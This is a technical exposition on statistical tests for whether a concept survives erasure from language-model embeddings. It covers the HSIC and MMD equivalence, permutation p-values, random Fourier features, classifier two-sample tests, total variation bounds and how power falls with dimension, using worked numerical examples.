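For a binary concept, HSIC and MMD are the same statistic up to a constant. Let $\pi$ be the share of class 1 and let $\mu=(1-\pi)\mu_0+\pi\mu_1$ be the kernel average over everybody. With a one-hot label, the covariance table has one block for each class, and the block for class $c$ is $\pi_c(\mu_c-\mu)$, where $\pi_c$ is the share of that class. So

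$$\mathrm{HSIC}=\sum_c\pi_c^2\,\|\mu_c-\mu\|^2.$$

With two classes, $\mu_1-\mu=(1-\pi)(\mu_1-\mu_0)$ and $\mu_0-\mu=-\pi(\mu_1-\mu_0)$. Each class contributes $\pi^2(1-\pi)^2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2$, which gives

$$\mathrm{HSIC}=2\pi^2(1-\pi)^2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2.$$

The same algebra holds for the biased estimators, with sample shares in place of population shares. Shuffling the labels leaves those shares unchanged, so HSIC and MMD rank the shuffles in the same order and give the same permutation p-value. *Nonpar MANOVA via Independence Testing* (Panda, Shen and colleagues, 2019) states this equivalence as a theorem, but the constant in its printed formula has the wrong sign for a Gaussian kernel and would make HSIC negative. Using any other label kernel that separates the two classes changes only the constant. For a binary concept, running or reporting both tests therefore provides no more evidence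 than using one.

The constant does affect comparisons of raw HSIC values. It is 1/8 when the two classes are equally common but about 0.016 when one class makes up 10% of the sample, so the same difference between distributions gives an HSIC nearly eight times smaller.

With several classes, HSIC still combines all the pairwise comparisons, but the weights are less obvious:

$$\mathrm{HSIC}=\sum_{s<t}\pi_s\pi_t\Big(\pi_s+\pi_t-\sum_l\pi_l^2\Big)\mathrm{MMD}^2(s,t).$$

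Panda and colleagues derive these weights, up to a constant, for distance covariance. They show that distance covariance matches the standard several-sample energy statistic, another distance-based test, only when there are two classes or all the classes are equally large. A weight can be negative, though the weighted sum can't. For example, with class shares of 90%, 5% and 5%, the weight on the pair of rare classes is about −0.0018.

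Rare classes are a problem in practice because they contribute little to HSIC. Class $c$ contributes $\pi_c^2\|\mu_c-\mu\|^2$, so if the concept is part of speech, a tag on 1% of tokens contributes 1/400 as much as an equally displaced tag on 20% of them. Setting the label kernel to $1/\pi_c$ for two tokens that share tag $c$, and 0 otherwise, changes the weight from $\pi_c^2$ to $\pi_c$ and reduces that ratio from 400 to 20. The test stays valid because shuffling the labels doesn't change the class shares. An auditor who cares about one rare tag can instead test that tag against all the others.

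### Four vectors by hand

We can work through each step with a small example in which Z has one coordinate, with observed values −1 and 1 in class 0 and −3 and 3 in class 1. As in the variance example, the classes have equal means but different spreads.

The linear kernel gives exactly 0, because both class means are 0. For the Gaussian kernel with $\gamma^2=4$, two values that are 2 apart have similarity $e^{-1}\approx0.368$. At distance 4 it is $e^{-4}\approx0.018$, and at distance 6 it is $e^{-9}\approx0.0001$. The three averages in the biased estimator are:

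- within class 0, $(2+2e^{-1})/4\approx0.684$
- within class 1, $(2+2e^{-9})/4\approx0.500$
- between the classes, $(2e^{-1}+2e^{-4})/4\approx0.193$

So $\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}{}^2_b\approx0.684+0.500-2\times0.193\approx0.798$. The witness function is 0.491 at −1 and 1, and −0.307 at −3 and 3, so it separates vectors near the centre from vectors in the tails, much as the rule $|z_1|>1.36$ did. The difference between its two class averages equals the squared MMD, 0.798.

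For HSIC, the entries of $HLH$ are $+\frac12$ for two vectors in the same class (including a vector paired with itself) and $-\frac12$ for two vectors in different classes. The same-class entries of $K$ add up to 4.736 and the others to 1.545, so

$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}=\frac{\frac12(4.736-1.545)}{16}\approx0.0997,$$

which is one eighth of 0.798, as the formula requires. The unbiased MMD estimate is −0.018. Both estimators are correct, and the gap between them is a warning about how little four vectors can say.

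There are six ways to give two of the four vectors the label 0. Swapping the class names changes nothing, so they form three pairs:

| Split of the four values | Labelings | MMD², linear | MMD², Gaussian | HSIC, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {−3, −1} and {1, 3} | 2 | 16 | 1.166 | 0.1457 |
| {−1, 1} and {−3, 3}, observed | 2 | 0 | 0.798 | 0.0997 |
| {−3, 1} and {−1, 3} | 2 | 4 | 0.466 | 0.0583 |

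Four of the six labelings have a Gaussian statistic at least as large as the observed one, so the exact p-value is 4/6. With the linear kernel, all six do, so the p-value is 1. The Gaussian kernel is sensitive to a difference that the linear kernel misses, but the test could not have rejected at level 0.05 with this sample, because even the most extreme split has a p-value of 2/6.

### From the statistic to a p-value

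Listing every labeling quickly becomes impossible. With 100 vectors in each class there are about $9\times10^{58}$ of them, so the auditor draws a random selection:

1. Fix the kernel and bandwidth without using the test labels, and compute the Gram matrix $K$.
2. Compute the statistic $T_0$ with the real labels.
3. Shuffle the labels and compute the statistic again from the same $K$. Do this $B$ times to get $T_1,\dots,T_B$. If the plan was to shuffle by author or within professions, use those shuffles here.
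4. Count the shuffles with $T_j\ge T_0$, and call this number $b$.
5. Report $p=(1+b)/(1+B)$.

If Z and C are independent, the real labeling is as likely as any shuffle of it. The $B+1$ statistics are therefore exchangeable, and $T_0$ is equally likely to hold any position when they are sorted. With 199 shuffles, $p\le0.05$ means that $T_0$ is among the ten largest of 200, which has probability 10/200. Ties can only lower this probability. The level is therefore exact for any number of vectors, any dimension and any kernel.

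The 1 in the numerator and denominator stands for the real labeling. Some software leaves it out and reports $b/B$. With 100 shuffles and a threshold of 0.01, the test then rejects when $b$ is 0 or 1, which has probability 2/101 under independence, almost twice the intended rate. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) warns that many packages report $b/B$ and that values of zero are especially dangerous in multiple testing. If an auditor runs 1,000 tests of true null hypotheses with 199 shuffles each, about five will have $b=0$, and a p-value of zero remains significant after any correction. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that $(1+b)/(1+B)$ is exact when the shuffles give distinct arrangements and none repeats the original. Most software allows repeats, which leaves the p-value valid but slightly conservative.

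The choice of allowed shuffles also affects whether the p-value is valid. Suppose an auditor of the four vectors uses only shuffles that exchange one vector from each class, thinking that these mix the labels best. There are four such labelings, and none of them reproduces the real split. Under independence, the real split is equally likely to be any of the three in the table, so it has the largest statistic one time in three, and then $p=(1+0)/(1+4)=0.2$. A valid p-value would be that low at most one time in five. To avoid this, the allowed shuffles must form a group, meaning that undoing a shuffle, or doing one after another, always gives an allowed shuffle. Shuffles within professions and shuffles that exchange whole authors both satisfy this.

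With more shuffles, the p-value depends less on the random seed. Near $p=0.05$, its standard error is about 1.5 percentage points with 199 shuffles and 0.7 with 999. When there are only a few authors, some shuffles should tie exactly with the real labeling, but rounding errors can break the tie, so the comparison in step 4 needs a small tolerance.

Permutation has competitors that avoid the repeated computation. For two samples of equal size $m$ from the same distribution, Sejdinovic and colleagues give the large-sample behaviour of the biased estimator as

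$$\frac m2\,\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}{}^2_b\;\to\;\sum_i\lambda_iN_i^2,$$

where the $N_i$ are independent standard normal variables. The weights $\lambda_i$ depend on the kernel and on the unknown distribution of Z, so no printed table of critical values can serve every representation. They can be estimated from the Gram matrix, and in three simulated settings this produced false rejection rates between 4.7% and 5.1% at a nominal 5%. A general bound that needs no estimates was far too cautious, with false rejection rates below 1%. The estimated version is accurate only for large samples, so permutation is the better default for an audit.

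### Large samples and random Fourier features

The Gram matrix grows with the square of the sample size. As Simai and colleagues point out, 16,384 vectors give $2.7\times10^8$ entries, or about 1 GiB in single precision. When they trained their eraser with exact HSIC on batches of that size, each pass over the data took eight times as long as with an approximation.

A test is less demanding than training because it needs no gradients and computes the kernel only once. Let the vector $s$ have entry $1/n_0$ for each example in class 0 and $-1/n_1$ for each in class 1. Then $\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}{}^2_b=s^\top Ks$, and a shuffle rearranges the entries of $s$. The auditor can stack the shuffled vectors as columns of a matrix, multiply it by a block of rows of $K$, and discard that block before computing the next. For 100,000 BERT vectors and 999 shuffles, this takes roughly $2\times10^{13}$ multiplications,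 which is practical on one GPU.

For still larger samples, or inside a training loop, the usual shortcut is random Fourier features. It relies on the fact that the Gaussian kernel is an average of waves:

$$k(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_\omega\big[\cos(\omega^\top(x-y))\big],\qquad \omega\sim N\big(0,\tfrac{2}{\gamma^2}I\big).$$

To approximate squared MMD without a Gram matrix, we can draw $R$ random frequencies $\omega_r$ and replace each vector $z$ with the $2R$ numbers $\cos(\omega_r^\top z)$ and $\sin(\omega_r^\top z)$, divided by $\sqrt R$. The squared distance between the two class averages of these numbers is the approximation. Computing time grows with the number of vectors times $R$.

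In the four-vector example, the sine averages are zero in both classes and the cosine averages are $\cos\omega$ and $\cos3\omega$. Squared MMD is the average of $(\cos\omega-\cos3\omega)^2$ over random $\omega$, which is 0.798 as before. The squared difference at a single frequency can be far from this average. It is 2.34 at $\omega=1$, 0.0016 at $\omega=0.1$, and zero at $\omega=\pi/2$.

Choi and Kim (2024) analyse this weakness in *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features*. Two different distributions can have the same average for every wave within a range of frequencies, and if all $R$ random frequencies fall in that range, the features have the same averages under both distributions. They prove that for any fixed $R$ there are infinitely many pairs of distinct distributions for which the approximate test's power stays barely above its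 level, however large the sample. The exact test with the same characteristic kernel would detect each of these differences given a large enough sample. If $R$ grows with the sample, however slowly, the approximate test also eventually detects every fixed difference.

A guarantee that holds only eventually is little help to an auditor with one dataset, so Choi and Kim also ask how many features are enough to match the exact test's best achievable detection rate. For densities with smoothness $s$ in $d$ dimensions, it is enough for the number of features $R$ to be of order $n^{2d/(4s+d)}$, where $n$ is the size of the smaller class. The test is then faster than the exact test, which takes quadratic time, only if $s>d/4$. For BERT's 768 coordinates, $s$ would have to exceed 192, which means roughly that many well-behaved derivatives, and nobody could check that. A fixed number of features is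 enough in easier cases, such as two normal distributions that share a known covariance matrix and may differ only in mean.

In their simulations, with 1,000 vectors per class in the main comparisons, the approximate test matched the power of exact MMD using 200 features in every setting except high-dimensional normal data, where it needed 1,000 features. On images of handwritten digits, it lost power when the images grew from 49 to 784 pixels, while the other methods changed little. The authors attribute this to the kernel approximation getting worse when the dimension rises and the number of features stays the same.

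The permutation test still controls false rejections for any $R$, even $R=1$, because the exchangeability argument holds as long as the auditor draws the frequencies without using the labels and keeps them the same for every shuffle. A rejection based on random features is therefore as trustworthy as one based on the exact kernel, but a non-rejection is weaker evidence. An auditor who gets a non-rejection should run the exact test if the sample is small enough, and otherwise report $R$ with the result.

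## Using a classifier as the test

MMD and HSIC search a family of functions that the kernel fixes in advance. An auditor can instead let the data suggest the function, by training a probe. Jerome Friedman proposed treating two-sample problems as classification problems in 2003, and Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set out the standard form of the classifier two-sample test. For a binary concept with equally large classes, it has five steps:

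1. Label the vectors 0 and 1 by class.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training part and a test part.
3. Train a classifier on the training part to estimate the probability of class 1.
4. Compute its accuracy on the test part, predicting class 1 when the estimate exceeds one half.
5. Compare that accuracy with its distribution under independence.

### From held-out accuracy to a p-value

The classifier is fixed after training, so if Z and C are independent and each test label is equally likely to be 0 or 1, each prediction is correct with probability 1/2. The number of correct predictions among $n_{te}$ test vectors then follows a binomial distribution with $n_{te}$ trials and probability 1/2. With 116 correct out of 200, the p-value is about 0.014.

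Test sets often contain a fixed number of vectors from each class. In that case, if the rule assigns a fraction $q$ of all vectors to class 1, its accuracy under independence has variance $q(1-q)/n_{te}$, which is at most the binomial value of $1/(4n_{te})$. The binomial p-value is therefore still valid, but it can be much too large when the rule assigns most vectors to one class.

Michel and Näf (2020), in *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*, give an example where this matters. Class 0 is a standard normal distribution in 12 dimensions. Class 1 is the same, except that 1% of its vectors come from a cluster shifted by 3 in two coordinates. They trained a random forest and applied it to 10,000 new vectors per class. With the usual cutoff of 0.5, its accuracy was 49.9% and the permutation p-value was 0.65. With a cutoff of 0.7, the forest assigned only 88 vectors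 to class 1, but 75 of them belonged there. Accuracy was still only 50.3%, for which the binomial distribution gives a p-value of about 0.19, whereas the permutation p-value was 0.0009. (An auditor who wants an unusual cutoff has to choose it on the training part.)

With a single split, a permutation test also takes little compute, because the auditor can shuffle the test labels and keep the classifier's predictions without retraining. Alternatively, the auditor can shuffle all the labels, and retrain and retest the classifier after each shuffle. Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, preferred retraining because it tests whether the training procedure can produce a classifier that beats chance, rather than whether this particular classifier does. The final version, *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two-Sample Testing* (Kim,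 Ramdas and colleagues, 2021), proves that both methods control the level at any sample size. Retraining may give slightly more power, since the shuffled accuracies can take more values, but for a neural probe the gain rarely justifies a thousand training runs.

Cross-validation makes retraining necessary. It divides the sample into folds and tests on each fold in turn with a classifier trained on the others. Each label is therefore used both to train some classifiers and to score another, so the binomial distribution no longer applies. For example, with 50 vectors from each class, a rule could leave out one vector at a time and predict the majority class of the remaining 99. Leaving out a vector puts its own class in the minority, so the accuracy is 0%, although the rule never uses Z.

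For each shuffle under cross-validation, the auditor must repeat every step that used the labels:

- training the classifier in every fold
- choosing hyperparameters, stopping times and cutoffs
- selecting coordinates by their correlation with the concept
- balancing the folds by class, unless the shuffles stay within folds

Steps that ignore the labels, such as standardising the coordinates, can stay the same for every shuffle. The eraser can also stay fixed, since the auditor fitted it on other data and its output is what is being tested. Five folds and 999 shuffles require 5,000 training runs, including five with the real labels. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) avoids retraining for each shuffle by using a rank-based statistic and a normal approximation for cross-validated results. The approximation relies on the training procedure being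 stable, meaning that changing one example barely changes the classifier.

### Power, and how to split the data

Suppose the trained classifier's true accuracy is $\frac12+\varepsilon$. Lopez-Paz and Oquab approximate the power of the test at level $\alpha$ as

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{n_{te}}-\frac12\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\frac14-\varepsilon^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. In the variance example, $\varepsilon$ is 0.16 for the best rule, and 40 test vectors give a power of about 66%. The exact power of the binomial test is a little lower, about 63%, because accuracy moves in steps of 1/40 and the formula ignores this. For small leaks, 80% power at level 0.05 takes roughly $1.55/\varepsilon^2$ test vectors, so about 620 for an accuracy of 55% and 15,500 for an accuracy of 51%.

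The formula contains the size of the test part but not of the training part, which affects power only through $\varepsilon$. More training data usually raises $\varepsilon$ and leaves fewer vectors to measure it with. Here is an invented case with 1,000 vectors:

| Training vectors | Test vectors | True accuracy | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 | 51% | 15% |
| 500 | 500 | 55% | 72% |
| 900 | 100 | 56% | 33% |

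The 90/10 split between training and test data, common in machine learning, gives the best classifier here but less than half the power of an even split. Kim and colleagues proved that an even split maximises power in large samples for a linear classifier with a fixed weighting matrix and classes of equal size. A neural network may need more than half the data to learn anything, so an even split is only a starting point.

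Lopez-Paz and Oquab tested two plain classifiers, a neural network with one hidden layer of 20 units and a nearest-neighbour classifier. One simulation compared a normal distribution with a Student's t distribution rescaled to the same mean and variance, a difference that no linear predictor with a convex loss could use. The network did almost as well as the best method, a specialised test for one-dimensional data, while a test that compares average ranks did worst. In another simulation, one variable was a noisy cosine of the other, and the network needed the fewest samples to detect the dependence. These simulations used a fast version of the MMD test that uses only a small share of the pairs, so they can't show that classifiers beat the full MMD statistic.

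Their experiments on real data did include full MMD. The articles came from a machine-learning conference and the photographs showed facial expressions. The table gives rejection rates over 500 trials at level 0.01:

| Comparison | Test size | Neural network | Full MMD | Fast MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian articles, same topic | 215 | 0.002 | 0.022 | 0.008 |
| Bayesian and deep learning | 216 | 1.000 | 0.906 | 0.262 |
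| Bayesian and learning theory | 138 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.238 |
| Bayesian and neuroscience | 394 | 1.000 | 0.952 | 0.972 |
| Learning theory and deep learning | 149 | 1.000 | 0.876 | 0.500 |
| Learning theory and neuroscience | 146 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.538 |
| Faces, same group | 201 | 0.002 | 0.018 | 0.008 |
| Positive and negative expressions | 201 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.578 |

The network matched or beat full MMD on every pair of topics, even though full MMD rejected true null hypotheses about twice as often as it should have. But articles on different topics differ in obvious ways, such as their vocabulary. An eraser is built to remove the obvious differences, so these results are weak evidence of how well a 20-unit network would detect any differences that remain.

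### What linear discriminants show about the cost of classification

Predicting individual labels is harder than deciding whether two distributions differ, so testing through a classifier might waste a lot of data. Kim and colleagues measured the waste for two normal distributions with different means and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Fisher's linear discriminant weights the coordinates by $\Sigma^{-1}(\hat\mu_1-\hat\mu_0)$ and predicts class 1 when the weighted sum is closer to that class's mean. Let $\delta$ be the true difference in means and $\rho^2=\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ its squared size relative to the noise. The theorem assumes a known $\Sigma$, a total sample $n$ that grows in proportion to the dimension $d$, and a $\rho$ that shrinks enough to keep the problem hard. For equally large classes and an even split, the power is approximately

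$$\Phi\!\left(-z_\alpha+\frac{n\rho^2}{\sqrt{32\pi d}}\right),\qquad\text{against an optimum of}\qquad \Phi\!\left(-z_\alpha+\frac{n\rho^2}{\sqrt{32 d}}\right),$$

where $z_\alpha=\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)$. The optimum is the highest power that any test can guarantee against all mean differences of size $\rho$.

Both expressions depend on $n$, $d$ and $\rho$ in the same way, so the classifier test achieves the optimal rate. It loses only a factor of $\sqrt\pi$, so it needs about 1.77 times as many vectors to match the optimal test's power. With the same sample, when the optimal test has 80% power at level 0.05, the classifier test has about 40%. Kim and colleagues found the same factor between a classifier test and a direct test when $\Sigma$ is unknown and both use only the variances of the coordinates.

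This result is of limited use for an audit because it covers differences in means, which a linear eraser removes. Detecting the remaining dependence takes a nonlinear classifier, and Kim and colleagues prove much less about those. They show that the test's power tends to 1 if the classifier's accuracy stays above one half by some fixed margin as the sample grows. They leave open how power behaves when a nonlinear classifier's accuracy approaches chance, as it tends to after good erasure.

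Gerber, Han and Polyanskiy (2023) prove in *Minimax optimal testing via classification* that, for smooth densities and several other broad families, some accuracy tests need close to the smallest possible number of samples. They construct the classifiers specially for each family, so the theorem doesn't cover an ordinary neural network. The classification rule with the fewest errors is not always the best one for testing. For some families, the classifier has to assign only a small region to one class, because its accuracy then varies less under independence. The cutoff of 0.7 in Michel and Näf's example helped for the same reason.

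### Unequal classes

With unequal classes, the best prediction can be the majority class at every $z$, even though Z and C are dependent. Suppose class 0 makes up only 10% of the sample in the variance example. The ratio of its density to that of class 1 is

$$\frac{p_0(z)}{p_1(z)}=2e^{-3z_1^2/8}\le2.$$

Class 0 is the better guess only where this ratio exceeds $0.9/0.1=9$, which never happens, so no classifier can beat the 90% accuracy of always guessing class 1. But $z_1$ is informative, since the probability of class 0 is 18% at $z_1=0$ and nearly zero when $|z_1|$ is large. The same happens whenever class 0 makes up less than a third of the sample.

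Other measures do register the dependence:

| Measure | Constant prediction | Best achievable |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 66% |
| AUC | 0.5 | 0.705 |
| Log-loss (lower is better) | 0.325 | 0.296 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies within the two classes. If the representation and the concept are independent, its expected value is one half for any rule and any class sizes, which is why Kim and colleagues define accuracy this way throughout. The maximum balanced accuracy is still 66%, which the rule $|z_1|>1.36$ achieves. An ordinary classifier with a cutoff of one half would put every vector in class 1 and have a balanced accuracy of 50%, so the auditor must either weight the classes equally in training or move the cutoff to the share of class 1.

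On 1,000 test vectors, the rule $|z_1|>1.36$ has an ordinary accuracy of 53%, about six standard deviations above the 47% it would average with shuffled labels, even though always guessing the majority class would score 90%. For a fixed rule, accuracy and balanced accuracy give the same permutation p-value because they rank the shuffles identically. It is a mistake to compare accuracy with that of the majority guess, or to use a cutoff that produces only majority guesses.

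AUC is the probability that a random vector from class 1 gets a higher score than a random vector from class 0, counting ties as half. It depends only on the ranking, so it needs no cutoff. In the variance example, the score $|z_1|$ has an AUC of $\frac2\pi\arctan2\approx0.705$. Bansal, Chen and Scott (2025), in *Conformal C2ST*, show that the ratio of the two class densities is the score with the highest possible AUC. They also took two normal distributions whose means differ by 0.5 and moved the boundary of the best linear classifier away from its optimal position. The accuracy test quickly lost power, while a test based on the ranks of the same scores lost none. A rank-based test still needs a suitable score, since using $z_1$ itself in the variance example gives an AUC of exactly one half.

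Log-loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the true class. In the variance example, the best predictor lowers it by 0.029 nats, which is the mutual information between Z and C. Log-loss uses all the information in the probabilities but penalises overconfidence, so a classifier can rank the vectors usefully and still have a worse log-loss than a constant prediction. Shuffling the test labels avoids this problem because it compares the classifier's log-loss on the true labels with its log-loss on shuffled ones. This amounts to comparing the classifier's average log-odds in the two classes. AUC is a sensible default for the p-value because neither the cutoff nor overconfidence affects it.

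Severe imbalance also harms training. Zhou and Yu (2026), in *From Imbalance to Evidence*, found that tests using the usual normal approximation then rejected too rarely under independence and lost power when the distributions differed. Their method divides the majority class's training data into blocks about as large as the minority class's training set. With 100 vectors in one class and 10,000 in the other, half of each goes to training, so the majority class gives 100 blocks of 50. The method trains a separate classifier to distinguish each block from the same 50 minority vectors and tests all the classifiers on the held-out half. It combines their p-values with a rule that allows for the shared data, then swaps the two halves and repeats the process to get a second combined p-value. It rejects at level 0.05 if either combined p-value is at most 0.0167 or both are at most 0.033. To save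 time, the auditor can train one network per training half, freeze its representation, and fit only a linear probe for each block.

### Choosing a probe without inflating the result

After linear erasure, the probe has to use more than class means. Logistic regression can detect differences in variance and covariance if it is given squares and products of the coordinates as extra inputs. Kernel classifiers, boosted trees and neural networks can find less regular differences. The earlier results on biographies and tweets showed that no one type is reliably best, so it makes sense to try several.

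Choosing the best probe by its accuracy on the test data inflates that accuracy. If the representation is independent of the concept, accuracy on a balanced test set of 500 examples has a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. If ten probes made unrelated errors, the best of them would then average 53.4% instead of 50%. Real probes make overlapping errors, so the inflation is smaller, but each random seed, layer and stopping time tried also counts as a separate attempt.

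The simplest remedy is to choose one probe by cross-validation within the training part and test only that probe. Lopez-Paz and Oquab point out that choosing a probe this way is always allowed. Averaging the predicted probabilities of several probes also leaves a single test. An auditor who wants to report every probe can compare the highest accuracy among them with the highest accuracy under each shuffle of the test labels, as in the joint test of several layers. This comparison can use the stored predictions, so no probe needs retraining.

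Duplicates cause false rejections that neither remedy fixes. Suppose Z is independent of gender, but 4% of the test biographies also appear in the training part because several websites published them. A nearest-neighbour probe matches each of these to its copy and predicts the correct label, and it classifies half of the rest correctly by chance. Its expected accuracy is $0.04+0.96/2$, or 52%, which is four standard deviations above chance with 10,000 test biographies. Shuffling the test labels doesn't correct for this, because it breaks the link between the copies' labels and the shuffled accuracies therefore centre on 50%. The auditor should search the original texts for exact and near duplicates before splitting, and either keep one copy or treat all copies as a single unit, as with tweets by one author.

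The way the vectors were produced can also reveal the label. When Lopez-Paz and Oquab used raw pixels to compare computer-generated images with real photographs, every test separated the two almost perfectly, however good the generated images looked. The generated images contained checkerboard-like patterns. An auditor could introduce a similar difference by computing the vectors for women and men in separate runs with different padding or numerical precision. Processing the examples in random order with the same settings prevents this.

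### From accuracy to a bound on the leak

An MMD value is hard to interpret as an amount of leakage, but accuracy has an exact connection to total variation distance. TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two classes assign to any region:

$$\mathrm{TV}=\sup_A\,|P_1(A)-P_0(A)|.$$

It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. For balanced classes, the best possible accuracy is $\frac12+\frac12\mathrm{TV}$.

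The proof takes a few lines. Any rule predicts class 1 in some region $A$ and class 0 elsewhere. It is right on a fraction $P_1(A)$ of class 1 and $1-P_0(A)$ of class 0, so its accuracy is

$$\tfrac12P_1(A)+\tfrac12\big(1-P_0(A)\big)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\big(P_1(A)-P_0(A)\big).$$

The difference on the right is never greater than TV. It equals TV when $A$ is the region where class 1 has the higher density, because adding points to that region or removing points from it can't increase the difference. In the variance example, this region is $|z_1|>1.36$, so TV is $0.497-0.174\approx0.323$ and the best accuracy is 66%, as before.

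Because every rule's accuracy is at most this maximum, any classifier provides a lower bound on TV. Let $A_0$ and $A_1$ be its accuracies within the two classes. Then $\mathrm{TV}\ge A_0+A_1-1$, and this holds for unequal classes too. To allow for sampling error, Michel and Näf subtract a margin from the observed values:

$$\hat A_0+\hat A_1-1-z_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{\hat A_0(1-\hat A_0)}{n_0}+\frac{\hat A_1(1-\hat A_1)}{n_1}},$$

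where $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the numbers of test vectors in each class. In large samples, this exceeds the true TV with probability at most $\alpha$. In the earlier sample of 200 vectors, the rule $|z_1|>1.36$ was right on 82 of 100 vectors in class 0 and on 50 of 100 in class 1. The estimate is 0.32 and the margin at level 0.05 is 0.104, so the auditor can report with 95% confidence that TV is at least 0.216. Equivalently, some classifier can identify the concept in balanced data at least 60.8% of the time.

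The bound can be far below the true TV. *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024) shows that, ignoring sampling error, the gap is twice the difference between the classifier's error rate and the lowest possible error rate. In the variance example, the lowest possible error rate is 34%. A classifier that guesses at random has an error rate of 50%, so it gives a bound of 0 even though the TV is 0.323.

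The formula also requires accuracy, not AUC. Bansal and colleagues prove that the best possible AUC is at least $\frac12+\frac12\mathrm{TV}$, and it is usually higher than this bound. Treating the AUC of 0.705 as an accuracy would therefore overstate the leak, giving a TV of 0.41.

Retraining with another random seed gives a different classifier and a different bound. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) separates this training variability from the uncertainty due to the finite test set. The margin in Michel and Näf's formula covers only the test-set uncertainty, which is enough because the bound is valid for any classifier fixed before testing. To report the highest bound from ten seeds, an auditor can compute each bound with $\alpha/10$ instead of $\alpha$.

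For a concept with more than two classes, the distances between classes bound the best possible accuracy but don't determine it exactly. Pinelis (2017), in *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds on the Misclassification Probability*, derives the tightest limits on the lowest possible error rate from the total variation (TV) distances between the classes, with each class weighted by its share. In practice it is simpler to compare each class with all the others combined, which gives a binary problem and a TV bound for each class, and to divide $\alpha$ by the number of classes.

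## How dimension and sample size limit power

In the variance example, 100 vectors per class are plenty for an auditor who already knows the rule $|z_1|>1.36$. MMD can detect the dependence without knowing the rule, because it searches a space of functions, but it needs many more vectors, and the number rises steeply with the dimension of Z. The same is true of HSIC for a binary concept, because it gives the same p-value as MMD.

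### Why an accurate estimate can still make a weak test

The usual MMD estimators have an error rate of $n^{-1/2}$ in every dimension, with the same constant, which is partly why kernel tests have a reputation for coping well with high dimensions. But Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) point out in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* that a small estimation error doesn't guarantee power. A test rejects only when the estimate is further from zero than chance would put it, so its power depends on the size of the population MMD relative to the noise, and the population MMD can be tiny.

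In the variance example with 768 coordinates, squared MMD is about 0.0000042 at a standard bandwidth. An estimator that ignores the data and always returns zero would be off by only that amount, but a test based on it would never detect the difference between the distributions.

Simulations have also added to the confusion, because their results depend on how the difference between the classes changes as coordinates are added. Suppose two normal distributions have unit variances, and their means are 0 and 1 when $d=1$. In higher dimensions, the first mean stays at zero, but the second could be $(1,0,\dots,0)$ or $(1,1,\dots,1)$. Reddi and colleagues note that Gretton and colleagues made both choices in different papers. Power fell quickly with dimension when the means differed in only one coordinate, and hardly fell when they differed in all of them.

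Reddi and colleagues propose a "fair" comparison that holds the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence constant as the dimension $d$ rises. KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of the two densities, taken over draws from one of them, and it governs how hard the distributions are for any method to tell apart. For a mean shift $\mu$ it equals $\|\mu\|^2/2$. As $d$ rises, it stays at 1/2 for the shift $(1,0,\dots,0)$ but grows as $d/2$ for $(1,1,\dots,1)$, so the second shift becomes easier to detect. For independence tests, Reddi and colleagues hold mutual information constant instead.

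They simulated four fair designs:

- two normal distributions whose means differ in one coordinate, with a Gaussian kernel
- the same shift between Laplace distributions, with a Laplace kernel
- two normal vectors with a fixed number of correlated pairs of coordinates, tested with distance correlation
- two normal distributions in which one coordinate has variance 4 instead of 1, which is the variance example

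Power fell with dimension in all four cases, at every bandwidth they tried. Removing the bias from distance correlation made the estimate more accurate but didn't restore the power. They traced the loss to the population quantity. With KL divergence held constant, squared MMD in the mean-shift design falls in proportion to $1/d$ at best, and exponentially if the bandwidth is badly chosen.

These are worked examples, and Reddi and colleagues say that a general theory was still to come. Constant KL divergence also may not be the right model for a language model's representations. Under that model, extra coordinates add only noise, whereas a real concept may leave traces in many coordinates, so that a longer vector contains more evidence. After good erasure, though, little evidence should remain even in a long vector.

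### The variance example in 768 dimensions

The Gaussian kernel is a product of one factor per coordinate, so average similarities multiply when the coordinates are independent. The $d-1$ unaffected coordinates contribute the same factor to all three averages in squared MMD, which gives

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\Big(1+\tfrac4{\gamma^2}\Big)^{-\frac{d-1}2}\left[\Big(1+\tfrac4{\gamma^2}\Big)^{-\frac12}+\Big(1+\tfrac{16}{\gamma^2}\Big)^{-\frac12}-2\Big(1+\tfrac{10}{\gamma^2}\Big)^{-\frac12}\right].$$

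The squared distance between two class-0 vectors averages $2d$, so $\gamma^2=2d$ is close to the value given by the median heuristic, which sets the bandwidth to the median distance between sample points.

| Coordinates | MMD² | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.094 | 66% |
| 10 | 0.011 | 66% |
| 100 | 0.00022 | 66% |
| 768 | 0.0000042 | 66% |

The leak is the same in every row, but it makes up a smaller part of the distance between vectors as $d$ grows. On average, the first coordinate adds 2 to the squared distance for two class-0 vectors and 8 for two class-1 vectors. With $d=768$, the other 767 coordinates add about 1,534 on average, with a standard deviation of 78 across pairs, so the difference of 6 between the classes is hard to detect.

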